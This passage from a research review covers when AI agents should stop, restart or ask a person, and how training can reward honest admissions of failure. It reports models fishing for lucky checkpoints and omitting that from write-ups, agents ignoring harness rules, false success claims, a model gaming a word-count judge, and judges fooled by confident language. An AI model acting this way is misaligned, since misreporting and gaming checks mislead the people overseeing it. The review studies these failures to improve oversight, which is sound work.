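Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. Their working notes show that they knew this. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with higher scores. Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. The write-ups described the methods in detail but left out that they were unhelpful, already known or both.

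Replication exposes this kind of inflation. If ten identical runs differ only by chance, the best will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and new runs of the chosen version will fall back to the average. But replication takes a lot of compute. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* scores each solution in a contest to speed up training by running it 200 times, which reduces the chance error to about a fourteenth of a single run's. If one run took an hour of GPU time, checking 15 ideas this way would take 3,000 hours.

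**Stating predictions in advance** takes almost no effort. Before an experiment, the agent records what it will measure, how many runs it will do and what gain would count as success. The harness should enforce this step, because instructing the agent to do it may not be enough. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents given research projects ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to get reviews.

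A successful prediction is also weak evidence if the agent made hundreds of them. *An Apple Picking Model for AI R and D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a language model's training code and kept about 20. If none of the 700 had worked and each had a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck, about 35 would have passed. The 20 have better support because they still helped when combined, making training about 11 percent faster.

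**Held-out tests** are tests that the agent never sees. Park and Choi cite SpecBench, which found that coding agents do better on visible tests than on held-out ones, and that the gap grows steeply with task length. But the people who write held-out tests can make mistakes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates, from an audit, that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

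This affects the evidence that agents are overconfident, because Kaddour and colleagues used 100 of those tasks. Suppose 30 of them were broken and the tests had failed correct work on every one. The true success rates would then be 65 percent for GPT, 52 for Gemini and 57 for Claude. Their average estimates after the work were 73, 77 and 61 percent. Even in this extreme case, all three would be overconfident on average, but Claude only slightly.

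Hidden answers also become less reliable as a check once models have trained on them. By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had probably been trained on the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, and its output did not mention the source.

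## Deciding whether to continue, change method or stop

When a run has stalled, the operator may be right to continue it even if success is unlikely, provided that another step would use little of the agent's budget. If the agent has something better to do with that budget, it may be right to stop the run even though it could still succeed.

### When to give up on one approach

Suppose the coding agent estimates a 70 percent chance that its current approach can succeed. If it can, each step has a 5 percent chance of completing the task, regardless of what happened before. Otherwise, no step will complete it. Success is worth 100 points, and each step subtracts 1.

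Every failed step is weak evidence against the approach. By Bayes' rule, the chance after *n* failures that the approach can succeed is

pₙ = (0.7 × 0.95ⁿ) / (0.7 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.3)

The numerator is the chance that the approach can succeed but has failed *n* times. The 0.3 is the chance that it can't succeed, in which case *n* failures are certain. The result is about 46 percent after 20 failures and 23 percent after 40.

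The next step succeeds with probability 0.05 × pₙ, so it is worth 5 × pₙ on average and costs 1. The agent should continue while pₙ is above 20 percent. Since pₙ falls from 20.5 percent after 43 failures to 19.6 percent after 44, the agent should stop after 44.

| Stop after | Chance of success | Average steps used | Average value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 failures | 45% | 15.0 | 29.9 |
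| 44 failures | 63% | 25.7 | 36.9 |
| 100 failures | 70% | 43.9 | 25.7 |

This rule is based only on the next step. That is enough here because pₙ falls with every failure, so once a step isn't worth taking, every later step is worth even less, and a longer plan can't make up the loss. The rule would be a mistake if a step that isn't worth taking by itself could lead to better ones. A textbook chapter, *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, shows that the one-step rule is optimal for problems like this one, with some extra conditions when there is no last step.

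An overconfident starting estimate does less harm than one might expect. If the agent starts with an estimate of 90 percent when the correct figure is 70 percent, it stops after 70 failures instead of 44, and the average value falls from 36.9 to 33.5.

In the calculation so far, stopping is worth nothing. If the agent could switch to an alternative worth 30, success with the present approach would be worth only 70 more than switching, and pₙ would have to exceed 1 / (0.05 × 70), or 29 percent, to justify another attempt. The agent should then switch after 35 failures.

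### When success becomes more likely with time

Now suppose the agent has to read code for 20 steps before it can repair anything, and each later step has a 10 percent chance of success if the approach can work. Under the one-step rule, the agent would stop immediately because the first step has no chance of success. Yet the whole plan has a net value of about 31, so the agent should start and not count the first 20 steps as failures.

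Real coding agents have such a waiting period. For *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of coding runs and tested each version afterwards. Among Qwen3-Coder's runs on SWE-bench Verified that reached a correct repair, the median first edit to the source code came at step 30, and 82 percent of those first edits were already correct. For GPT-6 Luna, the median was step 9.

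A cutoff that suits one model can sharply lower another's success rate. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) used recorded attempts at seven software bugs to compare one attempt of 30 model calls with a restart after call 16. Restarting raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 82.9 to 85.1 percent but lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 68.6 to 26.3 percent, because many of DeepSeek's successes came after call 16. Luna's small gain came from a single stalled attempt on one bug and did not recur on 12 new bugs.

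### Restarts and heavy-tailed run times

Restarting works best when run times are heavy-tailed, meaning that very long runs are common enough to dominate the average. In an extreme case, half of all attempts finish at step 4 and the rest never finish. The average run time without restarts is infinite, but an agent that restarts each unfinished attempt after step 4 finishes in 8 steps on average.

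To do this, one has to know that 4 is the right limit. In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published a sequence of limits that works without such knowledge:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The Luby sequence is extended by repeating all the limits so far and then adding one twice as large as the largest yet. In the example, the attempts long enough to succeed reach their fourth step at steps 12, 24, 28, 44 and so on of the whole search. Each succeeds half the time, so the search takes about 22 steps on average. More generally, if the best fixed limit would take L steps on average, the Luby sequence takes at most a constant times L × log L. No sequence chosen without knowledge of the run times can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

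The Luby schedule's guarantee assumes that restarts have no overhead and that there is no deadline. With 100 steps in total and a unit of 10, the agent gets attempts of 10, 10, 20, 10, 10 and 20 steps, then only the first 20 steps of a 40-step attempt. Few of Qwen3-Coder's attempts would reach an edit. Jain and Vedam tried several Luby schedules within 30 calls. Luna succeeded 46 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent without restarts, and DeepSeek never succeeded because no attempt was long enough.

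### Whether a fresh attempt is a fresh chance

The guarantee also assumes that attempts are independent. In the 70 percent example, after 20 failed steps the agent has 80 left and a 45 percent chance of success if it continues. If the risk of failure comes from the approach it happened to pick, restarting lets it pick again and raises the chance to 69 percent. If the risk comes from the task itself, the chance after a restart is still 45 percent, because the failed steps are also evidence that the new attempt will fail.

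For coding agents, the risk of failure seems to depend mostly on the task. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and agent software. Agreement between repeated attempts at the same task ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 0 means they agree no more than chance and 1 means they always agree. If half of all attempts succeed, agreement of 0.71 means that after one failure a second attempt succeeds only 0.5 × (1 − 0.71), or 14.5 percent, of the time. Attempts at one task may still be independent draws, as Luby's guarantee requires, but if the agent almost never solves the task, restarting will take a very long time to succeed even with the best limit.

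Srinivasan and colleagues also used the recorded runs to simulate restarts after 20,000 tokens, with a combined token limit for the old and new attempts. Continuing gave more successes at lower cost in 216 of 224 settings. Half of those settings had limits so tight that hardly any new attempt could finish, but continuing still did better in 111 of the 112 settings with the two looser limits. In one setting with a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7 percent of tasks and restarting solved 20.7 percent. The new attempt had only 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the project again.

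An accurate alarm doesn't help if the restart has no chance. Suppose half of the runs would succeed if left alone, and an alarm catches 90 percent of the failing runs but also stops 10 percent of the others. If a restart succeeds with probability *p*, Jain and Vedam's formula gives a change in the success rate of

0.5 × 0.9 × p − 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.05

The alarm is correct for 90 percent of runs whatever *p* is, but the restarts add 35 percentage points when *p* is 0.8 and lose 5 when it is 0. An operator therefore needs to know *p*, and measuring it takes many attempts. Jain and Vedam's cautious method requires 42 fresh attempts, all failing, to show that *p* is below 10 percent for one decision.

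### Monitoring an answer that keeps improving

Success can sometimes be partial. An anytime algorithm, such as a route planner, has a usable answer whenever someone interrupts it and tends to improve it with more time. A coding agent with 9 of its 12 tests passing is in a similar position if the operator would accept a partial repair.

Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, used dynamic programming to choose the stopping time while monitoring progress. The approach relies on a performance profile, a table from earlier runs that shows how likely each improvement is from each level of quality. At each check, the controller compares two quantities:

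- the value of stopping now
- the average value at the next check, minus the cost of running until then and the cost of checking

The agent continues only if the second is larger. To calculate the value at the next check, the agent assumes it will also make the best choice there, so it works backwards from the deadline.

Suppose a repaired test is worth ten steps of work, and the agent would repair an average of 0.7 tests in its next ten steps. Those repairs would be worth only seven steps, so the agent should stop unless the profile shows that slow stretches often lead to large gains. The backward calculation includes that possibility, but a rule based only on gains before the next check does not.

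How often an agent should check whether it has finished depends on how long a check takes. Suppose the agent can only tell by running the full tests, which takes as long as 4 steps, and each step has a 5 percent chance of finishing the task. Testing after every step would take as long as 80 steps on average. Testing every 40 steps would reduce this to about 5, but the agent would work for an average of 26 unnecessary steps after finishing. Testing every 11 steps minimizes the combined time spent on tests and unnecessary steps, which is then equivalent to about 15 steps.

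Current agents often keep working long after they have solved the task. Cim and colleagues found that in successful runs on two sets of software bugs, a median of 35 to 37 percent of Qwen3-Coder's steps and 54 to 60 percent of Laguna-XS.2's came after the first correct repair. Across all settings, about half to two thirds of these extra steps were checks such as running tests. These checks were unnecessary only in hindsight, because the agent could not see the benchmark's tests and its own checks might have exposed a wrong repair. Continuing was also risky, since 1 to 8 percent of the runs that reached a correct repair later broke it and failed.

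### What early stopping saves and loses

A monitor that stops failing runs has to save more than it costs. Liang and colleagues write *g* for the share of the agent's running cost that stopping avoids, *m* for the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and *r* for the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. The cost per success changes by a factor of

(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

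so it falls only if *g* is greater than *m* + *r*. When Claude Opus 5 monitored runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, it avoided 16.0 percent of the running cost, but its own calls added 44.9 percent and it stopped 4.3 percent of the successful runs. The cost per success rose by 35 percent, although Opus 5 ranked failures better than any other monitor in the study.

Liang and colleagues' small trained monitor did lower the cost per success for GPT-5.6 Luna on the same bugs, by 4.5 percent. The 425 runs would have cost $28.44 if they had all run to the end. Using the monitor saved about $1.55 but lost 3 of the 306 repairs. An operator with a queue of similar bugs could spend the $1.55 on about 17 more repairs, but one who needed these particular bugs fixed would have saved about 50 cents for each repair lost.

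False alarms add up over repeated checks, as they do with a patience rule. Ruan and colleagues therefore set a minimum share of would-be successful runs that must pass every check without being stopped, and divide the permitted losses among the checks.

Other experiments used different signals. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five models after each turn of recorded runs how much more budget they needed, or whether the task had become impossible. *EET* (2026) describes a method that uses records of earlier runs to end work on a software bug early, and compares it with simple turn limits. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small monitor on the text of coding runs.

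| Who or what stopped the run | Effect on success | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues' monitor, Luna on SWE-bench Verified | 1% of successes lost | 4.5% less per success |
| The same monitor, Luna on SWE-bench Pro | 28% of successes lost | 24% less per success |
| The same monitor, Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro | 8% of successes lost | 31% less per success |
| The agent's own "impossible" (Lin and colleagues) | 1.6 to 4.2 points lower | 28 to 64% fewer tokens on failed runs |
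| Records of earlier runs (*EET*) | 2.7% higher | 32% lower |
| Turn limits, in the same comparison | 10.7% lower | 41% lower |
| Wang and colleagues' monitor | Target of 5% of successes lost | 15 to 20% fewer tokens |

The savings in different rows are not directly comparable, because some cover only failed runs and others cover all runs. Turn limits saved the most in the comparison that included them, but they also stopped some runs that would have succeeded, as expected from a rule that doesn't depend on how the run is going.

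Agents tend to be late in judging a task impossible. In Lin and colleagues' study, after 60 percent of the budget had been used, models still rated failing runs as feasible more than 70 percent of the time.

### Matching the action to the problem

Stopping is only one of the actions available, and the right one depends on why the agent is stuck.

| Action | When it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
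| Retry | A temporary fault, such as a network error | The fault is permanent |
| Return to an earlier state | A recent change did damage or improved only a proxy | The mistake is older than the saved state |
| Change method within the run | The approach is wrong but the work so far is sound | The agent lacks a fact it needs |
| Restart with a summary or old edits | The agent keeps following a wrong idea | The wrong idea carries over |
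| Switch model | The agent lacks knowledge or skill | The task is hard for every available model |
| Ask a person | The request is unclear, or permission is missing | The answer takes too long, or the question was unnecessary |
| Stop and report | No other action is worth its cost | The run would have succeeded |

A crashed run is the easiest case, because abandoning it loses nothing. Jain and Vedam compared ways to use 60 calls on four hard bugs. One long attempt succeeded 5 percent of the time, and two attempts of 30 calls succeeded 9 percent of the time. Restarting only after the agent crashed by sending three invalid tool calls in a row also succeeded 9 percent of the time. The restarts helped only by using calls that crashed runs had left over.

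If the run is still working but the approach is wrong, the agent can change method without starting again. Kadu and Krishnan, in *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing*, tested an agent that switches to diagnosis after five poor steps. With Qwen-3-8B, it solved 2.7 percentage points more household tasks than a tree search that used the same amount of computation.

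In Wang and colleagues' system, an agent that restarts gets a fresh budget and no memory of the old conversation, but it can inspect the old edits and apply or discard them. With the alarm set to allow stopping 25 percent of runs that would have succeeded, this raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6 to 71.8 percent. Restarting from nothing after the same alarms gave 66.8 percent. Wang and colleagues kept the edits rather than a written summary because they had noticed that long summaries led the new attempt back into the old reasoning.

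Forcing the agent to keep its old edits may be worse than letting it choose whether to keep them. Jain and Vedam cleared the conversation after three invalid tool calls but left the files unchanged. None of 20 attempts succeeded, compared with 1 of 20 without the reset, and the average cost rose by 57 percent. With so few successes, the experiment can't show that the reset did harm, but the results don't justify the extra cost.

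Switching to a different agent program can help more than restarting the same one. Srinivasan and colleagues compared two agent programs that ran the same model on 7,102 shared tasks. With their full budgets, one solved 47 percent of the tasks and the other solved 33 percent. But tasks that were hard for one were usually hard for the other, so switching would not fix every failure. The comparison used complete runs, so it doesn't show how well a second agent can take over halfway through a task.

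To decide when to ask a person, an agent has to distinguish a hard step from an unclear request. If several shirts match a detailed order, it should compare them carefully, but if the order is only "find me a shirt", it should ask about size and colour. Matsnev had models give separate numbers for their confidence in the next action and for how unclear the request was, and made them ask when the second number was high. Half the household tasks in the test lacked a necessary detail. Matsnev scored the questions by F1, which is high only if the agent asks about most of the unclear tasks and few of the clear ones. Averaged over five models, F1 was 73 percent higher than with a single confidence number. F1 doesn't measure the time people spend answering.

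A contradiction between two of the 12 tests would be harder to catch this way, because the request looks complete until the agent has worked on both. Once it finds the contradiction, the agent should name the two tests and ask which is right.

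## Training a model to say that it is stuck

Training usually gives an agent no reason to report that it is stuck. If the agent earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 for anything else, an attempt that succeeds with probability *p* earns *p* on average. Admitting that it is stuck earns 0, so making an attempt is never worse on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about factual questions and examines how ten popular benchmarks score the answer "I don't know". Nine mark every answer right or wrong and give "I don't know" no credit. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which gives credit only for a patch that passes the tests.

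Such scores affect models even when nobody trains on them, because developers use them to choose between versions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

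### What an admission has to be worth

Now suppose that a fallback, such as undoing the changes and reporting that the task is unsolved, scores *c*, a number between 0 and 1. Success still scores 1 and an error 0. Attempting the task then has a higher expected score than the fallback only when *p* is greater than *c*.

Penalising errors has the same effect as rewarding a fallback. Subtracting *c* from all three rewards and dividing by 1 − *c* gives 1 for success, 0 for a fallback and −*c*/(1 − *c*) for an error, so a fallback reward of 0.75 is equivalent to an error penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the task, so that a model can guess when the penalty is small and abstain when it is large.

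This assumes that the grader recognises every error. An agent that knows it has failed can also claim success. Suppose the grader detects a false claim with probability *d* and subtracts *k* when it does, while an undetected claim earns the full reward of 1. A false claim is then worth (1 − *d*) − *dk* on average, and admitting the failure pays when

c > (1 − d) − dk

When *c* = 0.2 and *k* = 1, a grader that detects half of all false claims makes a false claim worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the agent does better to admit the failure. If the grader detects only 30 percent, a false claim is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, twice as much as the admission. The break-even point is *d* = 0.4.

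A larger penalty can make up for weak detection. With *k* = 3 and *d* = 0.3, a false claim is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. But the penalty also falls on true claims that the grader wrongly rejects. If that happens with probability *f*, a true claim is worth (1 − *f*) − *fk*, and this has to exceed *c*, or the agent would do better to report failure on finished work. Both conditions hold when

f < (1 − c)/(1 + k) < d

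With *c* = 0.2 and *k* = 3, the middle term is 0.2, so a grader with *f* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.3 is good enough.

The detection rate *d* can fall during training, though. Advani found that model judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion, so a model can lower *d* by sounding more certain.

The formula also applies only to an agent that knows it has failed, as in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark. An agent that is unsure may still claim success. With *c* = 0.2, *k* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, a false claim earns 0 on average, so an agent that thinks its repair has a 30 percent chance of being correct expects to earn 0.3 by claiming success and 0.2 by admitting doubt.

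### When the fallback pays too well

If the reward *c* for reporting that it is stuck is large, the agent learns to quit early. In the earlier stopping example, success earned 100 points, each step deducted 1, and the approach had a 70 percent chance of being workable. Adding *c* to that example changes when the agent should stop.

| Points for the report | Failures before stopping | Chance of success |
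|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 63% |
| 30 | 35 | 58% |
| 60 | 17 | 41% |
| 80 | 0 | 0% |

At 80 points, the agent does best by reporting that it is stuck before trying anything. That report would be false, since the approach would probably have worked.

Another danger during training is that the agent gives up on tasks it could still learn to do. If it currently solves 10 percent of some kind of task and *c* is 0.2, falling back is its best choice for now. But if it always falls back, it gets no more practice and never reaches the 70 percent it might have learned to solve.

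### Why training can collapse into always falling back

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, observed this collapse in a maze. A small neural network had to reach a goal within 50 steps or go to a safe square, which was much easier to reach. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. They trained the network with two standard policy-gradient methods, which sample several attempts at a task and make the better-rewarded ones more likely. With *c* = 0.4, the network went to the safe square every time within a few updates, and the same happened at every tested value of 0.3 or more. At 0.1 it stopped using the safe square, and at 0.2 it still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving.

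Once a policy has collapsed, ordinary training can hardly undo it. Suppose a model succeeds with probability 0.01, falls back with probability 0.98 and makes an error with probability 0.01. With *c* = 0.4, its average reward is 0.402. If the model sets these probabilities with a softmax, the usual way of turning scores into probabilities, the gradient on the score for success is

0.01 × (1 − 0.402) ≈ 0.006

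The factor of 0.01 is the probability of success itself, so the rarer success becomes, the more weakly training pushes towards it.

Arora and colleagues call their solution GracefulRL. It maximises

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so this objective heavily penalizes a near-zero probability of success. In the example, the gradient on the score for success is about 0.59, roughly a hundred times larger.

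The method weights each attempt by how rare its outcome was in the batch. Suppose that out of 16 attempts at a task, 1 succeeds, 12 fall back and 3 are errors. Leaving out a small smoothing term, the success gets a weight of 0.6/1 + 0.4/13 ≈ 0.63 and each fallback gets 0.4/13 ≈ 0.03, compared with ordinary rewards of 1 and 0.4. In a batch without a success, the method can only favour fallbacks over errors and does not encourage solving the task. At a success rate of 1 percent, 85 percent of batches of 16 contain no success. Consistent with this, Arora and colleagues found that more attempts per task improved the results.

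The log objective also favours different behaviour from the average reward. If attempts at a task succeed with probability *p* and the model chooses only how often to try, it should try a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of the time when *p* is below *c*, and always, as before, when *p* is at least *c*. With *c* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.1, it should try 22 percent of the time, whereas never trying would maximise the average reward.

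### GracefulRL on mathematics and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues trained one model to do mathematics at five levels of caution. Each problem came with an instruction that matched the value of *c*, from always attempting an answer at 0 to being "quite careful" and avoiding guesses at 0.8. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 percent and correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points.

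Most of the model's guesses had been wrong, so it lost little by withholding them. If 79.1 percent of its answers were wrong at *c* = 0, at most 20.9 percent were right. At *c* = 0.8 it therefore solved at most 17.8 percent and declined at least 73 percent. At most two thirds of the answers it did give were correct, still below the 80 percent that this setting requires.

The caution carried over to other subjects. On a benchmark of unanswerable and underspecified questions from fields such as medicine and history, the model's F1 score for declining rose from 0.47 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.68 at *c* = 0.8. A standard instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.59.

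Minesweeper is more like an agent's work because the model makes a series of moves, and revealing a mine ends the game. Clearing the board counted as success, and surviving to the last turn without clearing it as a fallback.

| Training | Success | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for a fallback | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL, *c* = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL, *c* = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
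| GracefulRL, *c* = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary policy gradient, *c* = 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without a fallback reward, the model hit mines mostly in the second half of the game, when a risky move was its only remaining chance of a reward. At *c* = 0.5, it made fewer errors and won more often. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely led it to positions from which it could finish more easily.

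The experiments did not include coding agents or other long tasks. A program could recognise each fallback they used, such as standing on the safe square. In a software project, someone has to define what counts as a fallback, and an agent that undoes its changes may still describe the result misleadingly.

### Rewarding an accurate estimate

An agent can report its chance of success instead of choosing between an answer and an admission. To train this, the reward has to be highest when the stated chance *q* equals the true chance *p*. The Brier score has this property. Its average value is

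p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on *q*, and the term before it is zero only when *q* = *p*. If the reward is minus the Brier score, it is therefore highest on average when the model states the true probability. For example, if *p* is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average Brier score of 0.24, and stating 0.9 gives 0.33.

Rules of this kind are called proper scoring rules. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between the estimate *q* and the outcome, the average penalty at *p* = 0.6 would be 0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.4*q* = 0.6 − 0.2*q*. This is lowest at *q* = 1, so the model would minimize its average penalty by claiming to be certain.

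A reward for accurate estimates alone would have a different flaw. A model could give an answer that it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a reward for being correct. Their method, RLCR, uses

reward = y − (q − y)²

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With an honest estimate, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so the model earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

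The logarithmic score is also proper, but adding it to the same reward for correctness does not work, because a answer that is certain to be wrong can earn more than one that may be right. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with a stated confidence of 0.5, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of 0, would earn 0.

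Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Rewarding only correct answers gave an accuracy of 63.0 percent, a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which means the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1 percent, the calibration error 0.03 and the AUROC 0.69. On six other sets of questions, RLCR reduced the calibration error to 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary training, but the model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

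An operator can use these estimates to decide when to fall back, by discarding answers below a chosen confidence level. Arora and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems, and GracefulRL solved more of them with fewer errors.

Using RLCR's reward during an agent's run needs care, because the agent can still influence the outcome after giving its estimate. Succeeding instead of failing raises the reward by

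[1 − (1 − q)²] − [−q²] = 2q

An agent that has stated a 10 percent chance of success therefore earns only 0.2 more by succeeding than by failing. If the trainer asks twice and adds up the penalties, two estimates of 10 percent make success worth 1 − 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.62 and failure worth −0.02, so the agent would do better to fail on purpose. Averaging the penalties prevents this, although a low estimate still leaves the agent with little reason to keep trying.

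### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from the task. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second output, the confession, which the model writes after its answer. In it, the model lists what a good answer should have achieved, reports whether its answer did so, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets more for admitting that it cheated.

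The model might also deceive this second judge, but Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the reward for the confession. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more reward on average. Lying in the confession may also work half the time, but the model can show exactly how it tricked the tests, which is easy to write and verify. If the judge accepts this honest account more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average than lying.

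One test of this used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words. It learned to put the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. In a letter from a chef, for example, it labelled an 11-word sentence "(12)". As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the violations in the answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. In its confession about the chef's letter, the model said that the answer did not meet the word counts.

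A newer training run allowed a further comparison of the model's confessions before and after training, using several tests of bad behaviour. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version more often gave the misbehaviour as the reason for failing an objective, while the earlier version tended to say it was unsure. Confessions changed little when the model had not misbehaved. On one test, where the model had a motive to do badly on purpose, full admissions became rarer after training. Most of the cases without a full admission were borderline, because the model admitted wrong answers but not the motive.

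The argument relies on the model knowing what it did wrong. Barak and colleagues report that models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally. This is a serious limitation for a stuck agent. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder after a command failed silently would have had nothing to confess until the first error appeared. Confessions also come after the work is finished, and their fixed format may leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

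### Did the training improve honesty?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubted that confession training had made the model more honest. In related experiments, training on honest reports had helped only in situations where the model would otherwise have lied. Marks saw no sign that OpenAI's training tasks pressured the model to lie in its confessions, and Barak agreed that the model confessed quite well before the training.

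OpenAI analyzed the trained model's faulty confessions and found confusion and ambiguity but no deliberate omissions. Marks asked for the same analysis of the model before training, and Gabriel Wu reported no deliberate omissions there either. This fits Marks's view that the training made confessions more thorough, which is useful but different from correcting a tendency to lie. Wu thought honesty might have improved as well.

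Marks had also suspected that the model had merely learned the preferences of its judge. Wu replied that the tests used tasks unlike those in training and a different judge, which asked about one specific kind of misbehaviour. Marks withdrew the objection. Wu acknowledged that longer confessions might still receive positive verdicts more often, and that on some tests the model also confessed slightly more often to things it had not done.

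They also disagreed about whether a separate channel for honest statements adds anything. Marks's group had trained models to use a marked section where lying was never rewarded. The models lied there about the same facts as in their ordinary replies, and no version of this method did better than training models to be honest in general. Barak thought OpenAI's results challenged this conclusion but agreed that it needed more work.

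Wu pointed to the word-count experiment as a case where the model learned to cheat and its confessions still became more accurate. Marks wanted to see the same training without the confession reward, and suspected that the confessions might have improved anyway. Barak expected their accuracy to stay flat without the reward. OpenAI had not run the comparison, so the experiment can't show how much the confession reward contributed.

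### The same training with different results

A model that admits its failures may stop doing so when further training does not reward it for admitting them. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to report failed searches, using 135 examples among 1,000, and then trained it for 300 steps with a reward only for correct solutions.

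A program checked every solution, so a false claim of success earned nothing, the same as admitting failure. In the earlier formula, *d* was 1 and both *c* and *k* were 0.

Feng and colleagues repeated this training 20 times with different random seeds. The models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the test problems, but they admitted anywhere from 26 to 90 percent of their failures. If two models each solve 40 of 100 problems, one could leave about 6 failures undisclosed and the other about 44. In some undisclosed failures, the model gave a wrong answer without comment. In others, it falsely claimed success, which happened in 9 to 28 percent of all failures, depending on the model.

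| Training | Runs | Problems solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo 1B, Countdown | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 46–61% | 0–99% |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 15–56% | 0–77% |
| Qwen 32B, Countdown, told to report failures | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown, different algorithm (PPO) | 8 | 23–26% | 67–81% |

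The two larger models also varied more in how many problems they solved, so their results are weaker evidence that disclosure is especially unstable. Small tests with some other model families did not show as large a spread.

Retraining barely changed the average rate at which the model admitted its failures. The original model admitted 68 percent of them, and the 20 retrained models averaged 63 percent, with ten above the original and ten below. Training did discourage honest admissions somewhat, because it makes everything in a failed attempt less likely, including an admission at the end. But removing this effect did not reduce the differences between runs, and it lowered the share of problems solved by about 6 percentage points.

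### A difference in rounding

Feng and colleagues found that tiny rounding differences during training were enough to change how often a model admitted failure. Each update used 32 answers, and they varied only how many the training program processed at once. This would make no difference to the update in exact arithmetic, but computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

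| Answers handled at once | Problems solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 19% |
| 2 | 35% | 52% |
| 4 | 44% | 84% |
| 8 | 41% | 79% |
| 16 | 37% | 85% |
| 32 | 33% | 64% |

When they repeated a run with identical settings, the results matched to the last bit in all five attempts.

The differences can also arise late in training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of training at step 150 and continued from it ten times, changing only the random choices used to generate later answers. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the resulting models admitted between 11 and 88 percent of their failures. The typical spread was much smaller, with a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

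A control experiment suggests that the instability arises because the training constrains the behaviour too loosely. Feng and colleagues taught a model to begin half of its responses with "Thanks for the question", with nothing to determine which half. After further training, the models used the phrase in anywhere from 0 to 90 percent of responses. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly. A developer who wants reliable reports of failure should therefore specify when the model should make them, and measure disclosure again after every training run.

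### Where an admission breaks down

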